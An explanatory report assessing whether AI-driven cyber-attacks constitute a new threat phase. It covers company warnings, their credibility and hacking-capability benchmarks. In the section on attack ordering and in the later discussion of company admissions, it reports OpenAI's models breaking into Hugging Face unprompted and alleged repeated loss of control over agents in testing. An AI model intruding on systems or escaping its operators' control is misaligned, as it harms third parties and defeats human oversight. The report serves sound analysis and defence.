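# Whether AI-driven cyber-attacks mark a new phase of threat, and how the evidence is assessed

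## What counts as an AI-enabled attack, and what a new phase would mean

A cyber-attack is an attempt to break into, disrupt or damage someone else's computer systems. Until recently, people planned and carried out these attacks themselves, using software that did only what it was programmed to do. AI models can now do part of that work, and sometimes all of it. In 2026, the companies that build these models began to speak of a break with the past. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, described "a different chapter" in August and told people to expect "ongoing" and "persistent" attacks, Tech.co reported in *OpenAI Leader*. More than 100 companies then signed OpenAI's open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" within months.

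Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that leads the country's defence against cyber-attacks, used similar words in the title of a December post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Yet in late November the agency had said that the AI-assisted attacks then under way exploited no new weaknesses, according to the journalist Alexander Martin in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Both statements can be true. Whether a new phase has begun depends on which change the phrase refers to and what evidence would show that this change has happened.

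### How an intrusion proceeds

POST, the UK Parliament's research office, lists state hackers, criminals after money, politically driven "hacktivists" and insiders among the people behind attacks. Their aims differ, but their intrusions (attacks that gain entry to a network) tend to pass through the same stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the risks from general-purpose AI, calls this sequence the "cyberattack chain".

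A criminal group that wants to attack a hospital might begin by finding out which of the hospital's systems face the internet, what software they run and who works there. To get in, it might use a password that leaked elsewhere, a flaw in the software, or phishing, which means sending messages that pose as something trustworthy so that an employee gives away a password or opens a harmful file. If this works, the group has a foothold, which is access to one point inside the network from which the attack can continue. That point may be a reception computer with nothing of value on it, so the group spreads towards the servers that hold patient records and tries to make sure that it can return if someone closes the first way in. The final step depends on the attacker. Spies copy data without drawing attention, saboteurs destroy it, and criminal groups often use ransomware, which is software that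 scrambles the victim's files and leaves them unreadable until the victim pays.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use, and an exploit is the code or procedure that uses it. NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, an assessment from May 2025, divides vulnerabilities by whether a fix exists. A zero-day has no fix yet, so even a careful organisation has little protection against it. Once the software's maker issues a fix, the flaw becomes a known vulnerability, and it stays dangerous on every machine where nobody has installed the fix. Attackers often don't need zero-days, which get the attention because finding one takes skill. The NCSC noted in its 2026 annual report that even state-linked hackers often used flaws whose fixes the victims had been slow to install, as Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks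 in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). A model that discovers zero-days and a model that quickly attacks unpatched machines would change the threat in different ways and harm different people.

By May 2025 the NCSC already thought it almost certain that attackers were using AI to research victims, look for vulnerabilities and develop exploits, deceive people into granting access, write basic malicious software and sort through stolen data. These tasks span an attack from start to finish, but using AI for each of them does not mean that a model can carry out a whole attack, because a failure at any step can end it. For example, if a hypothetical attacker has a 90% chance of getting each step right and cannot retry, it completes a five-step attack about 59% of the time and a twenty-step attack about 12% of the time. With one retry allowed at each step, at the same odds, the twenty-step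 figure rises to about 82%.

The ability to recover from mistakes therefore matters a great deal, and AI systems were weak at it in February 2026. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they failed to finish long attacks because they issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had already done, and could not get past simple errors without a person's help. The arithmetic also suggests why a modest gain in reliability could look like a sudden jump to outside observers.

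### Degrees of AI involvement

An agent is an AI model connected to tools so that it can work towards a goal over many steps, using the result of each step to choose the next. A chatbot, by contrast, answers a question and stops. People may still guide an agent or intervene in its work. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and measures, defines autonomy as the ability to operate without human intervention or guidance, and adds that most agents are not fully autonomous.

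An AI-enabled attack is a cyber-attack in which an AI system does part or all of the work, whoever directs it. The term covers three quite different situations:

- **Help to a human attacker.** A person carries out the attack and consults a model along the way. State-linked groups have used models to analyse disclosed vulnerabilities and to write code for hacking tools, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.
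- **Execution under human direction.** A person picks the target and makes the main decisions, while an agent carries out the steps. In a case that one AI developer reported in November 2025, its models did 80–90% of the work.
- **Autonomous attack.** The AI system itself chooses and carries out the steps, with no human direction between the goal and the result.

Researchers have proposed finer scales, several modelled on the one engineers use for self-driving cars. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) has six levels. At Level 0 people work without tools, at Level 2 a language model helps with planning while people execute, and at Level 5 the AI handles every security task in all conditions. In June 2025 its author placed most real systems in the middle of the scale and treated Level 5 as an aspiration. These scales work for developers, who can watch a system operate. Victims see commands arriving on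 their networks but cannot easily tell whether a person approved each one, so the evidence from real attacks can support only about three degrees.

Autonomy also differs from automation. *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (2025) distinguishes automated systems, which execute predefined rules, from autonomous ones, which make their own decisions in settings that nobody could fully predict. A worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine with no guidance after its release, is automated, and one spread across the early internet as long ago as 1988. Because a worm follows fixed rules, it fails on a machine without the flaw it relies on, whereas an autonomous agent can look for another way in.

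The phrase "attacks by AI" is also ambiguous about whether anyone ordered the attack. It can mean that someone used an AI system as a tool, or that a system broke in somewhere although nobody had asked it to. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) describes a case of the second kind, in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Whether anyone ordered an attack is separate from how autonomous it was, since a criminal who names a target and leaves the rest to an agent has ordered an autonomous attack. The remedies also differ. The police can act against the criminal, and a model's developer can act through safeguards, meaning the refusals, monitoring and access limits intended to stop misuse. A break-in that nobody ordered has no culprit of that kind, and preventing another depends on how developers train and contain their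 systems.

### Six claims in one phrase

Warnings about AI and cyber-attacks tend to make several claims in one sentence. For example, OpenAI wrote in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) that malicious actors were using AI to "scale attacks, lower barriers to entry, and increase sophistication". Any of these three could be true without the others. The idea of a new phase contains at least six claims, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

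| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | How that evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Models can carry out whole attacks | Tests on hacking tasks and simulated networks; break-ins by AI systems during testing | A test may leave out defenders, or cover one stage only |
| Attackers use models in this way | Investigations by AI developers, security firms and governments | Investigators see only the attacks they detect, and developers only their own models |
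| Less skilled people can now attack | Experiments with beginners who work with and without AI; cases with an identified attacker | The same people might have managed with older tools |
| Attacks are more numerous, cheaper or continuous | Incident counts, speed of exploitation, cost of running the models | Better detection also raises the counts |
| Harm has risen | Financial losses, stolen data, interrupted services | Losses have many causes, and some victims stay silent |
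| Attackers gain more than defenders | Flaws fixed compared with flaws exploited; speed of repair; expert forecasts | The two sides may gain at different times |

Several of these need to be more precise before anyone can test them. Whether models can carry out whole attacks depends on the target. The NCSC judged in 2025 that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were unlikely before 2027. That forecast covers only advanced attacks, so an agent could take over a neglected network from start to finish without proving it wrong.

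The claim about skill also has two versions. The first is that AI lets people attack who could not do so at all before. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) warned that more capable models could greatly expand the number of people able to attack. The second is that AI makes existing attackers better. Researchers call the difference AI makes to how well people do a task "uplift", and a beginner can get a large uplift and still be weak. The NCSC expected AI to lift novices "from a low base" and novices to use it for opportunistic information-gathering and disruption. The Center for AI Safety's *AI is assisting cyberattacks* distinguishes the lowering of the skill barrier, which it says has already happened, from autonomous attacks on critical infrastructure, which it treats as a future threat and considers far more dangerous.

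The number, cost and continuity of attacks can also change independently. Cheaper attacks need not be more numerous if attackers have few victims worth the trouble. An agent that probes one company day and night for a month might be recorded as one incident, as thousands of attempts, or not at all, so a yearly count of incidents could miss what Lehane's word "persistent" describes.

Whether AI favours attackers or defenders depends largely on the period considered. In September 2026 David Chismon, an NCSC official, argued that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders could, as Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). In its annual report that November, the agency argued that defenders had the "structural advantage", since they own the systems under attack and can change them, but that this advantage depended on investment and disciplined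 use. The two positions are compatible because Chismon was speaking of the short term. The companies' open letter implies a third timetable, a "defenders' window" in which defenders hold the advantage now but may lose it.

None of the six claims requires a new kind of attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI had mostly sped up or scaled up existing methods, and NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) likewise expects attackers to gain speed, scale and efficiency while their goals stay much the same. People who disagree about whether this is a new phase may therefore agree on every fact. It is more useful to debate how much AI increases the speed and scale of attacks, since even a very large increase can leave the methods unchanged.

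### Ability, use and harm

The claims about whole attacks and about skill concern ability, meaning what models can do or what people can do with them. Other claims concern use, meaning what attackers actually do, or harm, meaning what victims lose. Evidence of ability does not establish use, nor does evidence of use establish harm.

An AI model's ability to carry out cyber-attacks leads to real attacks only if criminals choose to use it and it works outside the laboratory. A criminal first needs access to a capable model, either by getting past its developer's safeguards or by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring. The criminal also has to prefer the model to methods that already work, such as using a leaked password, which costs very little. Good results in tests where the model can read a program's source code do not reliably transfer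 to targets whose code the attacker cannot see, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

By September 2026, software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates for months, a sign that someone was finding flaws much faster, but Martin reported no comparable rise in attacks. Officials still saw no matching rise in exploitation in early November. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. This is evidence that attackers are using AI, but it does not show whether attacks overall have become more frequent, because some attackers may just have switched to AI tools.

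An attack that uses AI may still do no harm, because it can fail or reach nothing of value. The NCSC judged the agents behind the autumn attacks noisy and easy to detect, but warned that later ones might not be. Even a damaging attack counts towards a rise in harm only if it would have done less damage, or not happened, without AI. This is the hardest part of the question, because nobody can observe what would have happened without AI. In February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described the evidence that criminals and states use AI as strong, but considered it uncertain whether AI had made attacks larger or more severe overall. Theft of data and passwords had increased, but the report judged AI's contribution limited and probably secondary to other causes.

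A monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, makes a similar distinction. In December 2025 OpenAI warned that its coming models would probably pose a high cyber-security risk. The monitor's entry, *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025), classifies the warning as a "hazard" rather than an "incident" because no harm had yet occurred.

Recorded harm is also an unreliable guide to what models can do, because models may be capable even in a year with few attacks, and losses can rise without anyone using AI. Developers can also misjudge their own models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender’s Window* that the Hugging Face break-in showed the company had underestimated what its models could do against real systems. In that case, the models' ability led directly to a real intrusion, without an attacker having to choose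 the tool or get past its safeguards.

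## What AI companies have warned of, and why their word is contested

Brockman's admission was one of a series of public warnings that OpenAI had begun eight months earlier. Over that time the warnings grew more definite, and other companies issued their own. Critics disputed the warnings, some because they thought the companies were exaggerating the danger and others because they thought the companies were causing it.

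### Warnings from December 2025 to August 2026

The series began on 10 December 2025 with OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). Its one measurement came from capture-the-flag tasks, self-contained hacking puzzles that end when the model recovers a hidden string. GPT-5 scored 27% on them in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI expected the trend to continue and was planning "as though each new model could reach" a level it calls High. It defines a High model as one that can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies and industrial sites.

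Axios, which received the notice first, reported that coming models were "likely" to pose a high risk. OpenAI's own text is more cautious, saying only that the company is planning as though they could. Unlike a forecast, such a precaution can't turn out wrong. Axios also noted that OpenAI gave no date for the first such model. Fouad Matin of OpenAI told the outlet that the main concern was models' growing ability to work for long periods, which makes brute-force attacks (which rely on many attempts) more practical. He added, "In any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily."

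OpenAI's action plan followed on 29 April 2026. OpenAI wrote that attackers were already using AI to improve phishing, scout targets, write malicious software faster and avoid detection, and that mid-range models were good enough to help them. It thought advanced cyber abilities would "almost certainly" spread around the world. It therefore wanted to get its most capable models to vetted defenders quickly, through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, and argued against restricting such models to a very small number of approved partners. It also warned of "a limited window of time to get it right".

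That same month, on 17 April, Lehane had asked industry leaders to tone down their rhetoric about AI, at a time when some of them faced personal attacks (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*).

The companies' tone changed after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. In mid-August Brockman called the break-in "a watershed moment" and a glimpse of what typical attackers would be able to do "in upcoming months". On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused training of some of its most advanced models. Lehane's Guardian interview appeared on 23 August and the open letter on 27 August. The letter's signatories included Google, Microsoft, OpenAI's main rival Anthropic, the security firm CrowdStrike, and the payment companies Visa and Mastercard, according to The Irish Times (2026). By signing, Anthropic and Google endorsed OpenAI's forecast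 word for word.

### Lehane's interview, sentence by sentence

*OpenAI Exec Tells People to Expect Routine AI-Driven Cyberattacks* (PYMNTS, 2026) quotes OpenAI executive Lehane as saying, "We are hitting a different chapter, a different moment within AI". He was talking about what the technology can do, but he named no test and no earlier level to compare it with, so almost any improvement could count as a new chapter.

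He then predicted that people will "be able to have ongoing, persistent attacks on you" by using open-source (more precisely, open-weight) models. He gave no date and spoke only of what people will be able to do, so a year without such attacks would not prove him wrong.

Lehane's claim that open models, many of them Chinese, are only months behind the best closed ones is much easier to check than the rest of his argument. Anyone can measure how long an open model takes to match a closed model's score on the same hacking tests. If the gap is six months, then in six months people will be able to run a model as capable as today's closed ones on their own machines, with no developer watching. Lehane did not draw this conclusion himself, but it would put a date on his prediction, which has none.

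He also told people that they would need "really superior models to fend them off". This prediction is also a recommendation, and OpenAI sells such models. In the letter OpenAI published four days later, however, the company and the other signatories advised organisations to use "capable, lower-cost models for broad coverage" and save the most advanced ones for the hardest problems. They also recommended ordinary measures, such as installing fixes and limiting who can access what. If that advice is sound, many organisations can do a great deal to defend themselves before they need a superior model.

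"It is just the reality of where we're going," Lehane concluded. No observation could count against that claim. Lehane also presents the direction as fixed, although how fast OpenAI develops its models is partly its own choice.

Lehane spent most of the rest of the interview on policy. He wanted mandatory American safety standards for the most advanced models, followed by international rules, and called for talks between the United States and China to begin soon, according to Madhyamam's *OpenAI official warns of persistent AI-driven cyber-attacks*. Tibiriçá reported in *OpenAI alerta para ameaça de ciberataques "persistentes" da inteligência artificial* that the standards would require developers to prove a model was safe before releasing it. Lehane also speculated that the new Congress in 2027 might offer an opening for such a law, though he gave no date for the attacks he forecast.

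### The letter, sentence by sentence

The letter opens with five sentences about the state of the world. In the first, the signatories write that there is a limited window in which to strengthen defences. OpenAI had used nearly the same phrase in April, so by August the window had been open for at least four months. The signatories don't indicate when it will close, so nobody can ever show that they were wrong about it.

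The second sentence contains the central prediction, that attacks will become far more widespread and sophisticated "in the coming months" as models around the world improve. The third describes hospitals, water treatment plants and other services as "at risk", which was true long before these models existed. In the fourth, the signatories report that AI already gives defenders new ways to fix old weaknesses, a claim that anyone can check against records of repaired flaws. In the fifth, they say that the digital world can become much more secure if everyone acts decisively. If it does not, they can always attribute the failure to a lack of decisive action.

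The rest of the letter is almost all advice. The signatories say organisations should treat cyber defence with the urgency of an ongoing incident. They want governments to fund it and to speed up the programmes that give vetted defenders access to restricted models, and AI companies to provide access, training and "significant funding". The letter contains no sums or deadlines, even for the companies that signed it, and cites no incident, figure or study to support its forecast. The signatories did not ask governments to regulate AI developers, although Lehane had called for that four days earlier.

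Few of the companies' predictions name an event, a date and a way to tell whether the event has happened, and a prediction without all three cannot clearly fail.

| Prediction | By when | Could it fail? |
|---|---|---|
| New models could reach the High level (OpenAI, December 2025) | No date | Hardly, since "could" allows for either result |
| Advanced cyber abilities will almost certainly spread worldwide (OpenAI, April 2026) | No date | Only if someone adds a date and names the abilities |
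| Typical attackers will gain abilities like those seen in the July break-in (Brockman, August 2026) | "Upcoming months" | Yes, if investigators can tell how much of an attack AI carried out |
| People will be able to mount persistent attacks with open models (PYMNTS, quoting Lehane, August 2026) | No date | Only if someone adds a date, since tests can measure the ability |
| Attacks will become far more widespread and sophisticated (OpenAI and co-signatories, August 2026) | "Coming months" | Only after someone chooses a count and a starting level |

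Brockman made a more specific prediction that attracted little attention. In the same August post, he said an open-weight model due at the end of the month was likely to accelerate the threat significantly, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. He linked to GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu. The event and date are clear, but the effect is harder to establish, because an investigator would have to show that attackers used this model and could not have done as well with an older one.

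More than three months after the letter, its central prediction has some support. The NCSC reports a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, which fits "widespread". The word "sophisticated" fits much less well, because the NCSC describes the agents behind the attacks as noisy and easy to detect.

Later developments have given the December notice more support. By August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its new Astra model had reached "Critical", the level above High. But OpenAI both defined and applied these levels, so its assessment is weaker confirmation than an outside test would be.

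### Reasons to discount the warnings

The most obvious reason the companies' warnings are contested is that they sell defences against the attacks they warn of. OpenAI used the December notice to promote Aardvark, its tool for finding flaws in code, alongside its planned access programme for defenders. After the July break-in, Brockman told Fortune (2026) that the world should aim for defenders "to spend 10 times as much compute defending", and OpenAI sells computing power in the form of access to its models. PC Gamer mocked the company's advice in a headline that began "it'd be a shame if something were to happen to your servers". The Next Web was kinder and credited Brockman with publishing useful instructions free of charge. His demonstration, in which ChatGPT found thirteen problems on his own website in about fifteen minutes, offered good advice to anyone with a website but also advertised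 OpenAI's product.

The companies also want particular laws. On 9 September Lehane published a list of rules he wanted Congress to pass, including common testing methods, independent assessment, incident reports and mandatory checks on a model's behaviour before release. OpenAI also backed four bills in California, where it had earlier opposed a safety law that it later tried to toughen. It has endorsed compulsory outside audits as well, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, was sceptical, and observed that companies that ask for regulation usually ask "to be regulated in a particular way". Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, accused the leading developers of hoping to create complicated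 safety rules.

Such rules could help large developers even if the rules are good. A company with billions in revenue can afford testing and audits more easily than a small competitor can. A duty to prove safety before release would also be especially hard on open-weight developers, who cannot monitor or withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. Those developers are the competitors Lehane named as the source of the threat, but the July break-in involved OpenAI's own closed models.

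*Be skeptical of OpenAI’s rogue hacker agent story*, an essay circulated on an Australian university's mailing list, argues that dramatic warnings help OpenAI persuade investors that AI is powerful enough to justify the company's valuation. It says the warnings also help persuade governments that only trusted companies such as OpenAI should be allowed to have AI. The Next Web noted that OpenAI filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public, at a valuation that CNBC put at $852 billion.

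Suspicion of AI companies' warnings predates the current models. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because of possible misuse. According to Fortune (2025), many academic researchers thought the danger was overblown, and some asked whether the announcement was a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full model months later.

Outsiders also cannot see much of the evidence. Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked OpenAI in August for its logs of the July incidents. On 2 September he called the reply "insufficient" because the company had not released the logs (Casar, 2026). Three days after OpenAI's first account of the break-in, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had explained neither how its models had worked together nor which of its controls had failed. More became public in August, when OpenAI published a longer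 report and researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that study AI risk, published their own. No outside group has done the same for the claims in the letter, which contains no evidence to examine.

Some of the harshest critics take the warnings seriously and object to the companies' handling of the danger. Experts who spoke to the Guardian accused AI companies of moving too fast, and David Krueger, a professor who specialises in AI, called their approach to safety "terrible" and "unacceptable", according to Tibiriçá's Portuguese account of the article. When others praised OpenAI for disclosing the July break-in, Krueger told them not to celebrate. "I will celebrate when they stop putting my life at risk," Common Dreams quoted him as saying.

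Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in AI safety, told PBS that OpenAI had given its agents the means to attack and then run them "in a very insecure environment with no monitoring". On her account, the break-in is evidence of careless testing at least as much as of a new kind of machine. Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper, similarly told Tech.co that the incident pointed to "a governance failure". Yet he also believed that AI's ability to attack was advancing faster than organisations' defences, so he shared Lehane's alarm but rejected part of the explanation for it.

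### Reasons to believe them

AI companies often see misuse before anyone else. When criminals use a company's model through its own service, the company can examine their requests, and Anthropic's November 2025 report of a state-backed espionage campaign came from this kind of monitoring. But companies lack this advantage with open-weight models, the subject of Lehane's main prediction. OpenAI can measure what these models can do, as anyone else can, but it has no special knowledge of who is using them.

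Some statements also hurt the companies that make them, so they are unlikely to be meant only to impress investors. Brockman conceded that OpenAI had misjudged its own models, weeks after the company had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), security expert Jessica Hebenstreit said that OpenAI's longer report on the break-in "paints OpenAI in a worse light", and her colleague Jake Williams called one oversight "nothing short of negligence". In November California sued the company over the attack and alleged that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026).

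These admissions are less damaging than they look, though. Hugging Face had already announced an attack by unknown AI agents when OpenAI came forward on 21 July, so keeping quiet would have been risky. Admitting that a model is more capable than expected also makes the model look good. Brockman told Fortune that the incident highlighted how good OpenAI's models were at cyber-security tasks. Some observers wondered whether the company had staged the incident, but Fortune found no evidence for this and noted reports that OpenAI's safety teams were alarmed.

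A company's actions are harder to dismiss than its warnings. OpenAI stopped some internal work on a new model in early August because of the model's cyber risks (*OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026), and later that month it also paused some training. Such delays set a company back against its rivals, so they are good evidence that OpenAI considered its own models dangerous, but much weaker evidence about what criminals will do with another company's models.

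Former OpenAI employees have also continued to issue warnings. David Robinson, who led transparency work on its safety team, resigned and called for safeguards like those of the nuclear industry. He wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026).

In October Axios reported that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately planning for the public reaction to a large-scale event, "most likely a cyberattack", that could cut off banking, the internet, power or water. *The Clause That Can’t Fire* (Herbst, 2026) relayed the report and added that the companies were also trying to educate members of Congress, in the hope of shaping the laws that would follow a disaster. OpenAI responded that its exercises covered a range of scenarios and that it treated none as inevitable.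 Anthropic declined to comment. If the report is right, these executives believe roughly what they tell the public, and they also hope to influence the rules.

The signatures of rivals and security firms add limited weight, because these companies all stand to gain from a forecast of more attacks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft compete with one another, but all of them sell AI, and CrowdStrike sells protection against attacks. Visa and Mastercard are somewhat more credible, since attacks on payments threaten their main business. Even so, the letter contains no sums or deadlines, so signing it committed them to little. Reports from outside the industry count for more. On 19 August, for example, the American cyber-security agency CISA warned about hackers' use of AI in attacks on infrastructure, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

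### How much a motive should count

When an AI company has a motive to issue a warning, the warning is weaker evidence, because the company might have said the same thing even if the threat were not real. The warning may still be true.

OpenAI profits from the fear of cyber-attacks, which weakens its warnings as evidence but is no reason to conclude that attacks will not increase. At worst, a self-interested warning should leave a reader's estimate unchanged. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose that a reader thinks a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and that a company with something to sell would issue the warning 95% of the time if the claim were true and 80% of the time if it were false. Hearing the warning should raise the reader's estimate only to about 54%. If the statement were instead an embarrassing one, which the company would make 40% of the time if it were true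 and 5% of the time if it were false, the estimate should rise from 50% to about 89%.

People's interests tend to shape the remedies they propose more than their account of the facts. Clem Delangue runs Hugging Face, which hosts open models. He agreed with OpenAI about what had happened in July, but concluded that safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret" and that every defender needs broad access to AI, Common Dreams reported. OpenAI sells closed models, and Lehane concluded that people need superior models to protect themselves from open ones. The sceptical essay on the mailing list also accepts that AI is becoming excellent at finding vulnerabilities but, unlike Lehane, predicts no loss of security as long as attackers and defenders have equally powerful AI. Access to the same models does not guarantee this, because a hospital may take months to install a fix that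 an attacker can study in a day. Evidence can settle whether the prediction is right, regardless of who stands to profit.

Self-interest can also lead a company to play down a danger. OpenAI has reason to stress the threat from other developers' models and to reassure people about its own, and the misjudgement Brockman admitted was too reassuring.

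## Tests on short hacking tasks

The capture-the-flag scores behind OpenAI's first warning came from short laboratory tests. Much of the public evidence about what models can do comes from such tests, and most of them cover only one step of an attack.

To build a capture-the-flag task, an author writes a small program or website with a deliberate flaw and hides a string of characters, the flag, where only someone who exploits the flaw can read it. The tester puts the target on an isolated machine, gives an agent a short description and some common security tools, and lets it work until it submits the flag or runs out of budget. The tester scores the attempt by checking whether the submitted string matches the flag, so nobody has to judge how good the attack was.

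Human hackers have long competed on such puzzles, and early benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing models) borrowed them. Cybench, from 2024, contains 40 professional-level tasks from four contests, according to Princeton HAL's *Cybench* leaderboard. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has its own set of 95 tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The tasks cover skills such as cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

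Tests on known vulnerabilities use flaws found in real programs rather than planted ones. The tester restores the version of a program from before a fix and has the agent attack it. CyberGym contains 1,507 such flaws from 188 software projects and counts a task as solved if the agent makes the program crash. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, objected that a crash is only an early step, because an attacker usually wants to control a program, not just crash it. Their benchmark has 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. It divides each attack into 16 stages, from reaching the faulty code to running any commands the attacker chooses. Software checks every stage, so an agent can't pass by claiming to have succeeded.

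The agent in ExploitBench receives the program's source code, the fix and a short description of the flaw. The test therefore measures whether a model can turn a published fix into an attack, not whether it can find a zero-day.

An ExploitBench score also includes credit for partial progress, so a score of 50% does not mean that the model exploited half the flaws. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI gives the model five attempts at each flaw and awards full marks if any attempt reaches the final stage. Otherwise, the mark is the number of different stages the model reached across the five attempts, divided by 16. The score is the average over all 41 flaws, so a model that reached eight stages on every flaw would score 50% without completing a single exploit.

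### Attempts, budgets and safeguards

The rules of a test can change a model's score as much as a new model does. OpenAI reported that when AISI tested GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, the model solved 66.7% of the expert-level tasks with one attempt each and 90.5% with five. If every task had been equally hard and each attempt independent, the model would have solved 99.6% with five attempts, so the failures must have been concentrated in tasks it could rarely or never do. Which score matters more depends on the target. An attacker can retry repeatedly on their own copy of a program, but the first failure on a monitored network may alert the defenders.

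Testers often limit a model's effort by capping its tokens, the small chunks of text that it reads and writes. AISI allowed 50 million per attempt on these tasks and found that performance kept improving up to the limit. Lee and Brumley instead allow 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. They argue that a limit on cost or time would penalise models whose providers charge more or respond slowly.

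Developers and outside testers often switch safeguards off for these tests, or use a version of the model that refuses less. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra without the safeguards it applies to customers, according to its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The version released to customers in September 2026 refused to write even a demonstration exploit. The published scores therefore show what someone could do by stealing the model, defeating its safeguards, or using an equally capable open-weight model.

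### Scores since 2025

The score on OpenAI's internal capture-the-flag tasks rose from 76% in November 2025 to 96.7% by mid-2026, when the company introduced GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the security firm MindFort. OpenAI has since retired the test because it is saturated, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum to be told apart.

Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, saw a similar jump on its own tasks. Its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that success on the hard tasks stayed near zero until mid-2025 and reached roughly 60% by late autumn. Two organisations found similar jumps at about the same time using different tasks, so the jump probably wasn't specific to OpenAI's puzzles. Some of Irregular's rise may come from better tools around the models, since its set-ups also changed over the period.

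AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the success rate on apprentice-level tasks at just over 10% in early 2024 and 50% by 2025. DIGIT reported that 2025 was also the first year in which a model completed an expert-level task, which can require ten years' experience. By spring 2026, Digital Watch reported, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the expert-level tasks, Anthropic's Mythos Preview 68.6% and GPT-5.4 52.4%. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 95.0%, with a margin of error of 9.8 points, against 85.0% for GPT-5.5.

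GPT-5.5 has four published scores on AISI's expert-level tasks, ranging from 66.7% to 90.5%. The number of attempts explains part of the spread, and changes to the tasks or to the model version may explain the rest. The margins of error are consistent with a set of only about 20 tasks, in which each task is worth five percentage points. Sol's ten-point lead over GPT-5.5 might therefore be noise, but the rise from a first solved task in 2025 to a score of 95% is much too large for that.

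The top reported score on ExploitBench reached 100% in about four months. In May 2026 Lee and Brumley found that the eight publicly available models they tested reached the faulty code on nearly every flaw and often caused a crash, but only GPT-5.5 produced a complete exploit, for a single flaw. Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available, produced complete exploits for 18 of the 41 flaws. An OpenAI table from the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced by the security firm Penligent, listed Sol at 73.5% and Mythos Preview at 74.2%. Mythos Preview's complete exploits covered only 44% of the flaws, so partial credit adds a lot to its score, though the two figures may come from different runs. OpenAI later adjusted its scoring and infrastructure, and in September it reported 78.5% for Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra.

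A score of 100% means a complete exploit in every task, but OpenAI suspects that contamination inflated the score. Contamination happens when a test's answers appear in a model's training data, and people often publish explanations of how to exploit old flaws. In one task Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different flaw in V8 and used that one instead. A real attacker could do the same against a browser that nobody had updated for years, but remembering old flaws would be of little use against an up-to-date browser.

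According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. On these, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. Contamination probably accounts for only part of Astra's drop from 100%, because the new version tests for complete exploits and some of its flaws may not allow one. OpenAI also noted that Sol scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits, which makes Astra's score a little over three times Sol's rather than about seven.

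New tasks avoid contamination but can saturate almost at once. SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering, uses 262 files made from 19 privately written programs, so that no model could have seen them. The first time OpenAI included it in a system card, Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks within four attempts.

Cybench and CyberGym have become less prominent. Neither is among the four public benchmarks OpenAI used to assess Astra's hacking ability. Cybench consists of puzzles from past contests, so models may have seen the solutions in training. In CyberGym, success means causing a crash, which public models could often do on V8 by May. Older tests like these are still useful for comparing smaller models and confirming that a model has reached a certain level.

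### Irregular's assessment of GPT-6 Astra

Irregular has tried to avoid both problems by testing models on current products. Its *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark of real phones, routers, databases and other software, with their normal defences in place where possible. Nobody plants a flaw or tells the agent where to look. The agent gets a starting point and an objective, such as reading a protected file, and may take any route to it. A hidden flag becomes readable only if the agent succeeds.

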